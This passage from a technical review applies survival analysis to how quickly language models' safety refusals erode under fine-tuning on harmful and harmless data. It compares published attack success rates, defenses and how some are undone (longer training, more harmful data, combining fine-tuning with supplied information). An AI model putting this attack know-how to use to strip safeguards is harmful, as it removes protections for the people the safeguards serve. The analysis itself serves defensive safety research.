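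This comparison assumes that the runs are independent for any given prompt. Runs that use the same order of training examples may break the same prompts for the same reasons. The share of prompts intact in both runs would then be too high, which would bias the result toward a rising hazard.

### The half-life of AI agents

The best-documented dispute over the shape of a hazard is about whether AI agents complete tasks, not whether they stay safe. Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025, reasoning that if a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them ends the attempt, then doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. Ord supported this by comparing curves visually rather than with a formal test.

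People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded at more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability. He added in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could also make an agent's hazard appear to fall.

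Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data. The logistic was applied to the logarithm of task length, so it is log-logistic in time. The estimated shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better AI models had lower hazards overall but not lower shape parameters. By the Bayesian information criterion, which is similar to AIC, the Weibull was better for seven language models and the logistic for the other seven.

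In February, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because every model's fitted shape parameter was significantly below 1. This agreement across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would lower all of their shape parameters together.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time, is only one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. Changing only the shape also has a large effect. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds under a Weibull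 with shape 0.6 (our calculation). Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's collection has 228.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the curves on task families left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, while the Weibull and the original logistic did about as well as each other. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The logistic estimate can also fall when a model's results improve. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper.

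Measuring task length by how long people take may also have affected the fitted shapes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily elsewhere. Success rates therefore hardly fall over that range, and H hardly grows. This would lower a fitted shape even if the hazard stayed constant as an agent worked through a task.

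METR ran most tasks several times, so Zhao could apply the test for repeated runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard fell within tasks. The comparison of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release and for three of the five leading models that could be tested in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, no leading model in the newer release showed a clear rise.

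These results also depend on the assumption that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts half an hour. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Data that record only whether whole tasks succeeded could not have revealed this effect.

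Fine-tuning studies can avoid the problem by testing checkpoints from the same run. Studies that compare separate runs of different lengths still have it, because many training schedules lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run may therefore do more damage than a complete 100-step run, where the rate falls faster.

### Comparing hazards with Cox regression

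Researchers often care less about the shape of the hazard than about whether a defense lowers it. Cox regression lets them estimate this without choosing a curve. It models the hazard of a unit with characteristic x as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × x)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may change over time in any way. If x is 1 for defended runs and 0 for the others, exp(b) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the defense halves the hazard at every moment.

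The method uses the order in which runs fail. Suppose two defended and two undefended runs are intact, and the hazard ratio is 0.5. Each undefended run has twice the hazard of each defended one, so the next run to fail will be undefended with probability 2 / (2 + 1), or two thirds. The baseline hazard cancels out. The fitted value of b is the one that makes the observed order of failures most likely.

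For the same reason, a hazard ratio doesn't show whether the hazard is constant. To test that, a researcher has to estimate the baseline cumulative hazard separately and plot it as before. Many failures in checkpoint data also have the same recorded time, so their order is unclear. The discrete-time regression described for competing risks handles such data more naturally.

Cox regression assumes proportional hazards: the hazard ratio between two groups stays the same over time. If it does, the groups' curves of ln H stay a constant vertical distance apart. *Predictors of mortality rate among adult HIV-positive patients on antiretroviral therapy* accepted the assumption partly because such curves did not cross. That criterion is too lenient, since two curves can move much closer together without crossing.

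The HIV study also used a more formal check based on Schoenfeld residuals. At each failure, the residual is the value of a characteristic for the unit that failed minus the average the model expected. In the example with four runs, the model expects the run that fails to be undefended with probability two thirds. Counting an undefended run as 1 and a defended one as 0, the residual is +1/3 if an undefended run fails and −2/3 if a defended run does. With a constant hazard ratio, the residuals average zero throughout. If they go from mostly positive to mostly negative, the defense is losing its advantage. The test found no significant trend (p = 0.70), although a small study can easily miss one.

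A trend in the residuals may come from heterogeneity. If a defense halves the hazard of every prompt in the earlier example, from 30% to 15% for weak prompts and from 1% to 0.5% for strong ones, the pooled hazard ratio at the first try is correctly 0.5. By the eleventh try, the pooled hazard is 3.0% with the defense and 1.9% without it, a ratio of 1.6. The defense now appears to make the model less safe, because more of the weak prompts have survived to this point with the defense than without it.

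Vaupel and Yashin show that even in a randomized trial, a treatment with a constant effect on individuals can seem to fade or grow stronger as the makeup of the groups changes. A researcher can estimate the defense's effect on each prompt by testing the same prompts in several runs with and without it. The survival curves in this example also rank the two conditions correctly, since 57% of prompts are intact after ten tries with the defense and 47% without it.

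## Refusal under fine-tuning on harmful examples

Fine-tuning papers usually publish the ASR at a few checkpoints but not the results for each prompt, so most formal tests of the hazard can't be run. The published percentages are still enough for a rough estimate, and we calculated the hazards, cumulative hazards and slopes below from them. We start with training on harmful examples because it can remove refusals within a handful of steps.

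### Six gradient steps

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested it on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

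The hazard in each two-step interval is the share of intact requests lost:

- Steps 0–2: (98.5 − 77.6) / 98.5 = 21%
- Steps 2–4: (77.6 − 23.6) / 77.6 = 70%
- Steps 4–6: (23.6 − 12.1) / 23.6 = 49%

The cumulative hazard is H(t) = −ln(intact share / 98.5%). Dividing by 98.5% excludes the requests that the model already answered before training.

| Gradient steps | ASR | Intact | Intact requests lost since last test | H(t) | Slope of ln H against ln t |
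|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 98.5% | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 21% | 0.24 | – |
| 4 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 70% | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 12.1% | 49% | 2.10 | 0.95 |

If the hazard were constant, the three losses would be equal and the slope would be 1 throughout. A constant-hazard curve through the first and last points predicts an ASR of 51% at step 2, more than twice the actual ASR. A Weibull curve through steps 2 and 4 predicts 98% at step 6, which is ten points too high. The log-logistic, whose hazard can rise and then fall, predicts 93%, which is closer but still too high.

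Without the checkpoint at step 2, the tests at steps 4 and 6 would have given a slope of 0.95, and a researcher could easily have reported a constant hazard.

Random variation in the choice of test requests can't explain the pattern. If the requests are independent, the 95% intervals for the three losses are roughly 17–26%, 64–75% and 38–60%. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

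Qi and colleagues argue that the collapse was fast because safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of each answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. During the harmful fine-tuning, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's output probabilities changed most there.

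This may also explain the slow start. As long as a refusal remains the likeliest opening by a wide margin, training can erode that margin without changing many answers. Once the margin is nearly gone, a further step can tip a large share of the requests. (The next section deals with a theory that also predicts a slow start, with damage growing as the fourth power of training time.)

### How much of that shape is real

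The curve comes from one run and gives percentages only for the whole group of requests, so calculating the hazard requires assuming that once the model stops refusing a request, it never refuses it again. The hazard in the third interval depends heavily on this assumption. If the model had gone back to refusing one in ten of the requests it had stopped refusing by step 4, and had done so by step 6, the net loss of 11.5 points would correspond to a gross loss of about 19 points, and the hazard in the third interval would be 80% instead of 49%. The same correction would raise the hazard in the second interval only from 70% to 72%. The model likely did return to refusing some requests, because the researchers sampled the answers.

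Heterogeneity among the requests could also produce the late fall in the hazard. After 25 passes through the 100 examples, the ASR averaged 88.9% over three runs, just one point above its level at step 6. So about 11% of the requests seem to be unaffected by this training, or at least never to get an answer that GPT-4 scores as a 5. If we leave them out, the intact shares become 87.4, 66.5, 12.5 and 1.0 points, and the losses are 24%, 81% and 92%. The last figure depends on a difference of about three requests, so it could easily change. Still, a hazard that rises throughout, combined with a small group of unaffected requests, fits the four numbers as well as a hazard that rises and then falls.

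The evidence for the early rise is stronger, but a learning-rate warm-up could have produced some or all of it. Qi and colleagues used a ten-step warm-up for a defense they tested and list results for ordinary training without it separately, so this run probably had none, though they don't say so explicitly. With such a warm-up, the second pair of steps would have been about 2.3 times as large as the first if the schedule started at a tenth of the full rate, and 5 times as large if it started at zero. The cumulative hazard grew five times as much in the second interval as in the first, so a warm-up from zero could account for the whole rise.

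### Slower curves and a different clock

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a different sign of failure, the most likely first word of the answer. In the models they tested, refusals usually begin with "I" and harmful answers with "Sure". During training on 100 harmful examples, "Sure" completely replaced "I" within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and after around 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2-7B. Their plots show that the ASR starts to rise at about the same time as the balance between the two words starts to shift.

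These figures give one lifetime per model, each known only to within about five steps, so they can't support a hazard estimate. The opening word is also an imperfect proxy for failure. When Hu and colleagues rewrote the harmful answers to begin with "I can help with this", the ASR after training was 100%. A tester who measured refusal only by counting answers that start with "I" could have missed the failure entirely.

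Llama-2's refusals collapsed after about as many examples here as in the earlier experiment. The collapse took about five times as many steps here, mostly because each step used fewer examples. Hu and colleagues used eight examples per step by default, so 20 to 25 steps amount to 160 to 200 examples. Qi and colleagues used up to 64 per step, and their model had seen roughly 200 to 260 examples by step 4, when three quarters of its refusals had gone. The comparison is loose, since one study trained all the weights and the other trained a small set of added ones.

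Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) report a much flatter curve in *RefusalGuard*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method that freezes the weights and learns small edits to the model's internal activity. Their defense, also called RefusalGuard, penalizes edits along the internal directions associated with refusal.

| Checkpoint | ASR, standard training | Prediction from a constant hazard | ASR with RefusalGuard |
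|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| 200 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| 400 | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| 700 | 31% | 32% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 41% | 12% |

An exponential through the first and last points predicts every other point to within two percentage points. The slope of ln H against ln t between checkpoints 100 and 1,000 is 1.0. Of the harmful fine-tuning curves considered here, this one best fits a constant hazard. The half-life is about 1,500 on the checkpoint scale, compared with about three gradient steps in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

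I would not put much weight on it, though. The paper introduces these results as part of an analysis of training on ten harmful examples, but the tables omit the training data and the unit for counting checkpoints. They also report no repeated runs. In the paper's main results, the defended model's ASR is 2% or less after harmful training, but in these tables it starts at 7% and ends at 12%, so the two sets of results must come from different tests or settings.

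The same tables show that whether the hazard is constant can depend on what it is measured against. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured "cone drift", which is how far the model's refusal directions have turned from where they were before training. It rose quickly at first and then more slowly, from 0 to 0.07 over the first 100 units and from 0.25 to 0.31 over the last 300. Measured per unit of cone drift, the hazard roughly quadruples between the first interval and the last.

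At a drift of 0.07, the standard run had an ASR of 11% and the defended run 10%, but the defended run took four times as long to reach that drift. RefusalGuard therefore seems to slow the drift of the refusal directions much more than it protects refusals at a given level of drift. This interpretation rests on a correlation in two runs, but it suggests that an attacker could undo much of the defense's effect by training for longer.

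### Why a dose sweep is not a run followed in time

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues trained six models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each combination. A run counted as a successful attack if the model afterward refused at most 20% of the test requests. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

| Model | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25, 50 or 100 examples |
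|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Reading the bottom row as a survival curve could be misleading. On that reading, seven of 18 runs fail at the first dose, a hazard of 39%. Four of the remaining 11 fail by the second, a hazard of 36%, and the last seven all fail by the third. The hazard would appear roughly level over the first two doses and then rise to 100%.

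Every cell in the table is a fresh run from the original model, with its own examples, starting values and training order, so no run that stayed intact at 5 examples went on to 10. A hazard is the chance that a run fails given that it has survived so far. It doesn't apply to a dose sweep, which doesn't follow any run from one dose to the next.

Runs with more harmful examples also trained for longer. Each run made three passes through its data in batches of four, so by our calculation a run with 5 examples took about 6 steps and a run with 100 took 75. If a model keeps refusing after 5 examples, the reason may be the small number of examples or the small number of steps. To separate the two, researchers would have to hold one fixed while varying the other.

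A sweep can estimate a model's tolerance, the smallest dose that breaks it under a given recipe. Every run is censored, meaning that it gives only an upper or lower bound on the tolerance. If a model fails at 10 examples, its tolerance is 10 or less, and if it stays intact, its tolerance is higher. Most of the variation here is between models, not between seeds. Llama and Yi always failed at the lowest dose, and Tulu and OLMo-2-7B never failed below 25 examples. The 18 runs at each dose are therefore closer to six independent observations than to 18.

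The results still vary somewhat with the random seed. In a separate set of runs, Lee and colleagues found no successful attack on OLMo-2-13B with 5 or 10 examples, although four of the six runs in the table succeeded with those numbers. They also excluded a seventh model, Mistral-7B, because it refused only 16–18% of the harmful requests before any training, so its refusal rate had little room to fall.

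Results depend as much on how "failure" is defined as on the amount of harmful fine-tuning. The study's measures disagreed on 9,653 answers. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe even though they contained no recognizable refusal phrase. The share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of each model so that training could not change them. When asked for a program to steal company data, one of these models only restated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical".

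With 100 harmful examples, freezing made almost no difference to explicit refusals, which stayed near zero in all six models. But it reduced the share of unsafe answers in every model, from 89–95% to 23–63% in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing therefore delayed the event only if the event is defined as a harmful answer rather than the loss of an explicit refusal. A survival curve for these runs would need deflection as a separate state.

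### Safeguards that start before fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning can remove refusals in six steps, researchers have built protection into the model's original training. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests whether a model can resist harmful fine-tuning if it never learned the dangerous material. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

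The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The paper reports more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training, with no loss of unrelated abilities.

As survival data, this result is right-censored. The study measured knowledge rather than refusal, using multiple-choice biology questions as a harmless proxy for dangerous expertise. Its 10,000 steps therefore can't be compared directly with the six steps of the Llama-2 experiment. Accuracy on such questions also changes gradually, so a lifetime can be measured only after someone chooses the score that counts as failure.

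Suppose we choose a threshold score, and a run of 10,000 steps stays below it. The zero-failure bound would put the hazard below 3 in 10,000 per step, but only if the hazard is constant, which seems unlikely here. Training on more text about a subject adds to a model's knowledge, so its score should rise steadily towards any fixed threshold and then cross it. The hazard would be close to zero for a long time and then rise, and the run's 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

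The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so getting around their ignorance required no fine-tuning. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. None of the tested defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Tests that use fine-tuning alone therefore overstate how long the whole safeguard lasts against someone who can do both.

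In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that removing dangerous text may not be enough, because a model may work out the dangerous part from what remains. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which saying what a drug does is harmless but naming a drug that causes a given injury is harmful. They trained small models on text about this world and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. With all the harmful statements removed, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was still 43.2%, because the models could reverse the harmless statements. With the harmful statements rewritten as warnings, it was 62.0%. Removing every mention of an injury brought the ASR close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

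The paper's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of the training text. The model learns to judge its own output as it writes and to stop after an "Unsafe" verdict. In the artificial world, the SRP model had an ASR of 2.2% after fine-tuning and an accuracy of 75% on safe questions. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text, SRP also lowered the ASR under fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful data.

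Each of these percentages comes from a single test at the end of fine-tuning. For SRP in the artificial world, 97.8% of the requests had not failed by then and are right-censored, while the other 2.2% failed at some unknown earlier time. The cumulative hazard at that point is 0.022, compared with 0.57 for filtering alone. If the two hazards are proportional, SRP cuts the hazard by a factor of about 25, however the hazard changes over time. If SRP only delays the damage, its advantage could disappear in a longer run, as it did for all six defenses at the highest learning rate in *A Few Steps Further*.

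The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents on a topic, so it is closer to the strictest filter in the artificial world than to the one that failed. The strictest filter greatly reduced accuracy on the safe questions because they were about the same drugs. *Deep Ignorance* tested for damage to unrelated abilities, which a topic filter is least likely to harm.

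### What happened when others tested the safeguards

*Deep Ignorance* reviews the literature and concludes that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo safeguards added after a model's original training. One such safeguard, TAR, simulates attacks during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them. Its developers reported that it survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, but two later evaluations found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. *Deep Ignorance* cites these evaluations as its reason for not using TAR.

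Lee and colleagues re-tested SPPFT, a published defense that freezes a band of middle layers during fine-tuning. Its developers had evaluated it on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers. After training with SPPFT on plainly harmful examples, the four models whose bands the developers had published refused only 0–19% of harmful requests, down from more than 92%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well as freezing the published band.

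Whether a defense appears to work can depend on the type of training data. Hu and colleagues compared several defenses by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a useful task with harmful data mixed in.

| Defense | ASR, explicit harmful answers | ASR, milder toxic dialogue | ASR, data with no overt harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Safety examples added to the data | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Safety examples tied to a secret prefix | 84% | 2% | 11% |
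| Projection of the weight changes (Safe LoRA) | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| Llama Guard as a data filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The last column averages five runs with longer training, so the columns differ in more than the data. Even so, the added safety examples would have looked like a complete success if tested only on the milder dialogue. Results also varied widely between runs. For Safe LoRA in the last column, the standard deviation over the five seeds was 29 percentage points, so a single lucky run could have made it look like a working defense.

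GradShield does best in this comparison, but it works differently, by filtering the fine-tuning data. It scores each example by how far it would push the model from starting its reply with "I" toward starting with "Sure", and discards the examples with the highest scores. The model trains on fewer harmful examples but is no more resistant to them, and only a company that controls the fine-tuning can apply the filter. When 90% of the data was harmful, one round of filtering left the ASR at 95%, and a second round lowered it to 25%.

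Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the data. Qi and colleagues used warm-up with a defense that penalizes changes to the first few tokens of an answer. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the defended model's ASR was 4.6% with warm-up and 29.1% without it. The undefended model's ASR was about 89% either way. The penalty has almost no effect during the very first steps, so if those steps are large, they do much of the damage before the penalty starts to work.

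Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence when they repaired attacked models by subtracting the largest components of the weight change. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes through the harmful data but only 35% after eight. An attack designed to defeat the repair reduced this recovery to zero. Their layer freezing protected Llama at 5 and 10 harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of a mixed dataset, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%.

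That makes freezing useful against accidents, because a customer with a few bad examples in a large dataset stays within the safe range. It helps little against an attacker, who can choose how much harmful data to include. Protection against attackers should be judged by the shortest lifetime under any setting available to them. A published figure is only an upper limit on that lifetime, because an untested setting could give a shorter one.

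## Refusal under fine-tuning on harmless data and successive updates

A customer can damage a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on data that contains no harmful examples. In some settings, 100 ordinary questions and answers are enough, and the damage can grow each time the customer fine-tunes the model on a new task. Studies of such training rarely report more than two or three time points, so their results can rule out some hazard shapes but seldom identify one. We calculated the hazards, slopes and percentage losses below from the published figures.

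### Collapse within 100 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used a form of preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, which reduced its ASR to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The ASR was 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000, a difference of three requests on a test of 330.

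The average hazard per example was:

- First 100 examples: −ln(0.3304) / 100 = 0.011
- Next 4,900 examples: ln(0.3304 / 0.3212) / 4,900 = 0.000006

The hazard fell by a factor of about 1,900. If it had stayed at 0.011, practically no refusals would have survived 5,000 examples.

These figures come from separate runs, and the 5,000-example run did not continue from the 100-example run. In the main experiments, each run made five passes through its data with 20 examples per step, so 100 examples took 25 steps and 5,000 took 1,250. The ratio is fifty to one whether measured in examples or steps. There is no published result for the longer run at step 25, when its ASR could have been well above or below 67%. If the learning rate declined over the whole of each run, it also differed between the two runs during their first 25 steps.

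The same team gave two models extra safety training and compared fine-tuning all the weights with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the ASR before fine-tuning and after 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
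| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When all the weights were trained, the attack success rate (ASR) was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100 in five of the six rows. A lower ASR would mean a higher survival rate for refusal, but a survival curve can't rise, so these pairs can't describe a single group of requests for which refusal, once lost, never returns.

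With LoRA, more of the damage came later. In the four rows that start at 0%, the slope of ln H against ln t is 0.3, 0.3, 1.4 and 0.5, from top to bottom. The three slopes below 1 suggest a falling hazard. The slope of 1.4 depends on an ASR of 0.1%, which is less than one request in 330, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Why the damage levels off

When all the weights are trained, fine-tuning probably keeps changing the model during the plateau, which makes the plateau harder to explain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%, the Llama model with 256 safety examples scored 66% before fine-tuning, 52% after 100 examples and 31% after 5,000. The longer run changed the model much more than the shorter one, yet its ASR was 11 points lower.

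The MMLU scores suggest another explanation. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may give answers too poor for a judge to call harmful, which would lower the ASR without restoring any refusals. Incoherence would then be a competing risk. The study did not record incoherent answers separately, so its results can't show how often this happened.

Differences between requests could also produce the plateau. Suppose 32% of requests never fail under this kind of training and the rest have a constant hazard of 4.3% per example. The ASR would then be 67% after 100 examples and 68% after 5,000, as in the first experiment.

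The ASR could also level off because the model starts refusing some requests again. If it stops and resumes refusing requests at constant rates, and is about twice as likely to stop as to resume, the ASR levels off near 68%. Only testing the same requests during the first 25 steps could begin to separate these explanations.

### A mathematical argument for accelerating damage

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts that, under three conditions, harmless fine-tuning instead does almost no damage at first, but that the damage then accelerates. It measures the damage as alignment loss, L, the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. If the original model's answers were already ideal, L equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts.

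For a small change d in the weights, the loss is approximately

L ≈ ½ dᵀFd

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answers respond to weight changes in each direction. The first condition is that only a few directions have a large effect on refusals. We can call these the sensitive directions.

The proof then follows the weights during training. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let G be the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have changed by

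d(t) = −t g + ½ t² G g + smaller terms

The second condition is that g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the first term does almost no damage. The third is that G g does have such a component, of size at least γ when weighted by F. The path of the weights therefore bends into the sensitive directions, and the movement there grows as ½γt². Substituting this into the formula for L gives

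L ≥ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time t multiplies this bound by 16. If the first update already points into the sensitive directions, movement in those directions grows with t instead, and the loss grows with t².

The published proof has a gap. It subtracts an error term that may grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. It is still plausible that the KL divergence initially grows as t⁴. If the initial direction of training leaves the answers unchanged to first order, their probabilities change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of that change. But different contributions to the change could cancel, so this argument does not guarantee a minimum rate.

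### From alignment loss to a hazard

Alignment loss is an average, so a further assumption is needed to turn it into a hazard. Suppose each prompt fails when L passes that prompt's own threshold, and the thresholds follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The share of prompts still intact is the share whose thresholds are above L. If L grows exactly as the bound does, then

S(t) = exp(−L(t)/m) = exp(−γ²t⁴ / 8m)

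This is a Weibull curve with shape 4. Its hazard grows as t³, so doubling the training time multiplies the hazard by eight.

The paper gives no evidence that the thresholds are exponentially distributed. If they instead follow a Weibull distribution with shape a, the survival curve has shape 4a, and a = 0.25 gives a constant hazard. A measured shape therefore can't confirm or refute the fourth-power law unless researchers also record the alignment loss at each checkpoint. The law is also only a lower bound on early loss, so a loss that grows as t² would satisfy it, because t² is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

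The shape also depends on the learning-rate schedule. In the proof, training time advances in proportion to the learning rate, so a linear warm-up from zero would turn a shape of 4 in training time into a shape of 8 in steps.

The paper's experiments do not test growth over time, because they report harmfulness only at the end of training. They do support the first condition, since a few directions accounted for most of the measured sensitivity in the two models tested. When all of a model's weights were trained, a score for how far they had moved in those directions also separated most of the damaging datasets from the ordinary ones, but it did not do so clearly for LoRA. The paper does not measure γ because the calculation would take too much computing power.

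Two results also limit how widely the theory applies. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 before LoRA training and 1.10 after, whether it was trained on dialogue summaries or math problems. Either the three conditions did not hold in these runs, or the runs were too short for the damage to appear.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the sensitive directions change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest curvature for refusals was 11.2 times as high as before in one part of the final layer, but it had fallen in the middle layers. The main proof treats F as fixed, and changes this large could make the loss grow faster or slower than t⁴.

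One more checkpoint in the 100-example run would have helped distinguish between possible failure patterns. If the run had 25 equal steps and ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 67%, the ASR at step 10 would have been about 3% under a Weibull shape of 4, 36% under a constant hazard, and 56% if the model never complies with 32% of requests.

Of the curves measured so far, the six-step run on harmful examples comes closest to the predicted acceleration, with a slope of 2.6 between its first two tests. But harmful examples train directly against refusal, so for this run the theory would predict a loss that grows as t² and a shape of 2. The slope had fallen to only about 1 by the last interval.

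The best match for harmless data comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, in which Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave a model safety training and then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The average harmfulness score stayed fairly stable for the smallest amounts, rose quickly in the middle of the range and then leveled off. If the score tracks the share of failed prompts, the hazard rose and then fell, as in a log-logistic curve with β above 1. The score stayed fairly stable for over a thousand examples, whereas the fully fine-tuned models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* had collapsed after 100.

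### Refusals that return during training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of harmless examples and measured its harmful compliance repeatedly during training. With one set, the damage had mostly disappeared by step 300. Another set did little damage throughout. With the third, harmful compliance rose, then fell only partway back and remained the highest of the three.

They followed some runs to step 1,000. Training on 1,000 ordinary examples left the ASR at 4%. When they replaced some of these with harmless examples of a more damaging kind, the final ASR depended heavily on the share replaced:

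| Share of more damaging examples | ASR at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 94% |

When damaging examples made up an intermediate share of the data, the ASR rose sharply during training and then partly fell back. A developer who tested only the final checkpoint would have missed the peak. When nearly all the examples were damaging, the ASR stayed high at the later checkpoints. The average harmfulness score was also similar at steps 300 (2.56) and 1,000 (2.47), although the two figures may come from different runs.

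Because the ASR falls in these runs, modeling them requires a multi-state model with separate rates for failure and recovery. Those rates can't be estimated from the published averages. An ASR that stays at 30% could mean that the same requests keep failing, or that as many requests recover as newly fail.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model at first becomes less likely to refuse in general, but that refusals of harmful requests can recover once it learns a narrower rule that fits the training examples. This would make the recovery rate rise during training. The explanation is tentative because their evidence comes mainly from comparing datasets, and many of the conditions were run only once.

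Deliberately restoring refusals can take very few examples. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Even without more training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR of the Llama model safety-trained on about 10,000 examples from 59.6% to 2.1%. The ASR of the model safety-trained on 256 examples fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. The team concludes that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. If so, a few refusals in a customer's data could greatly change the recovery rate.

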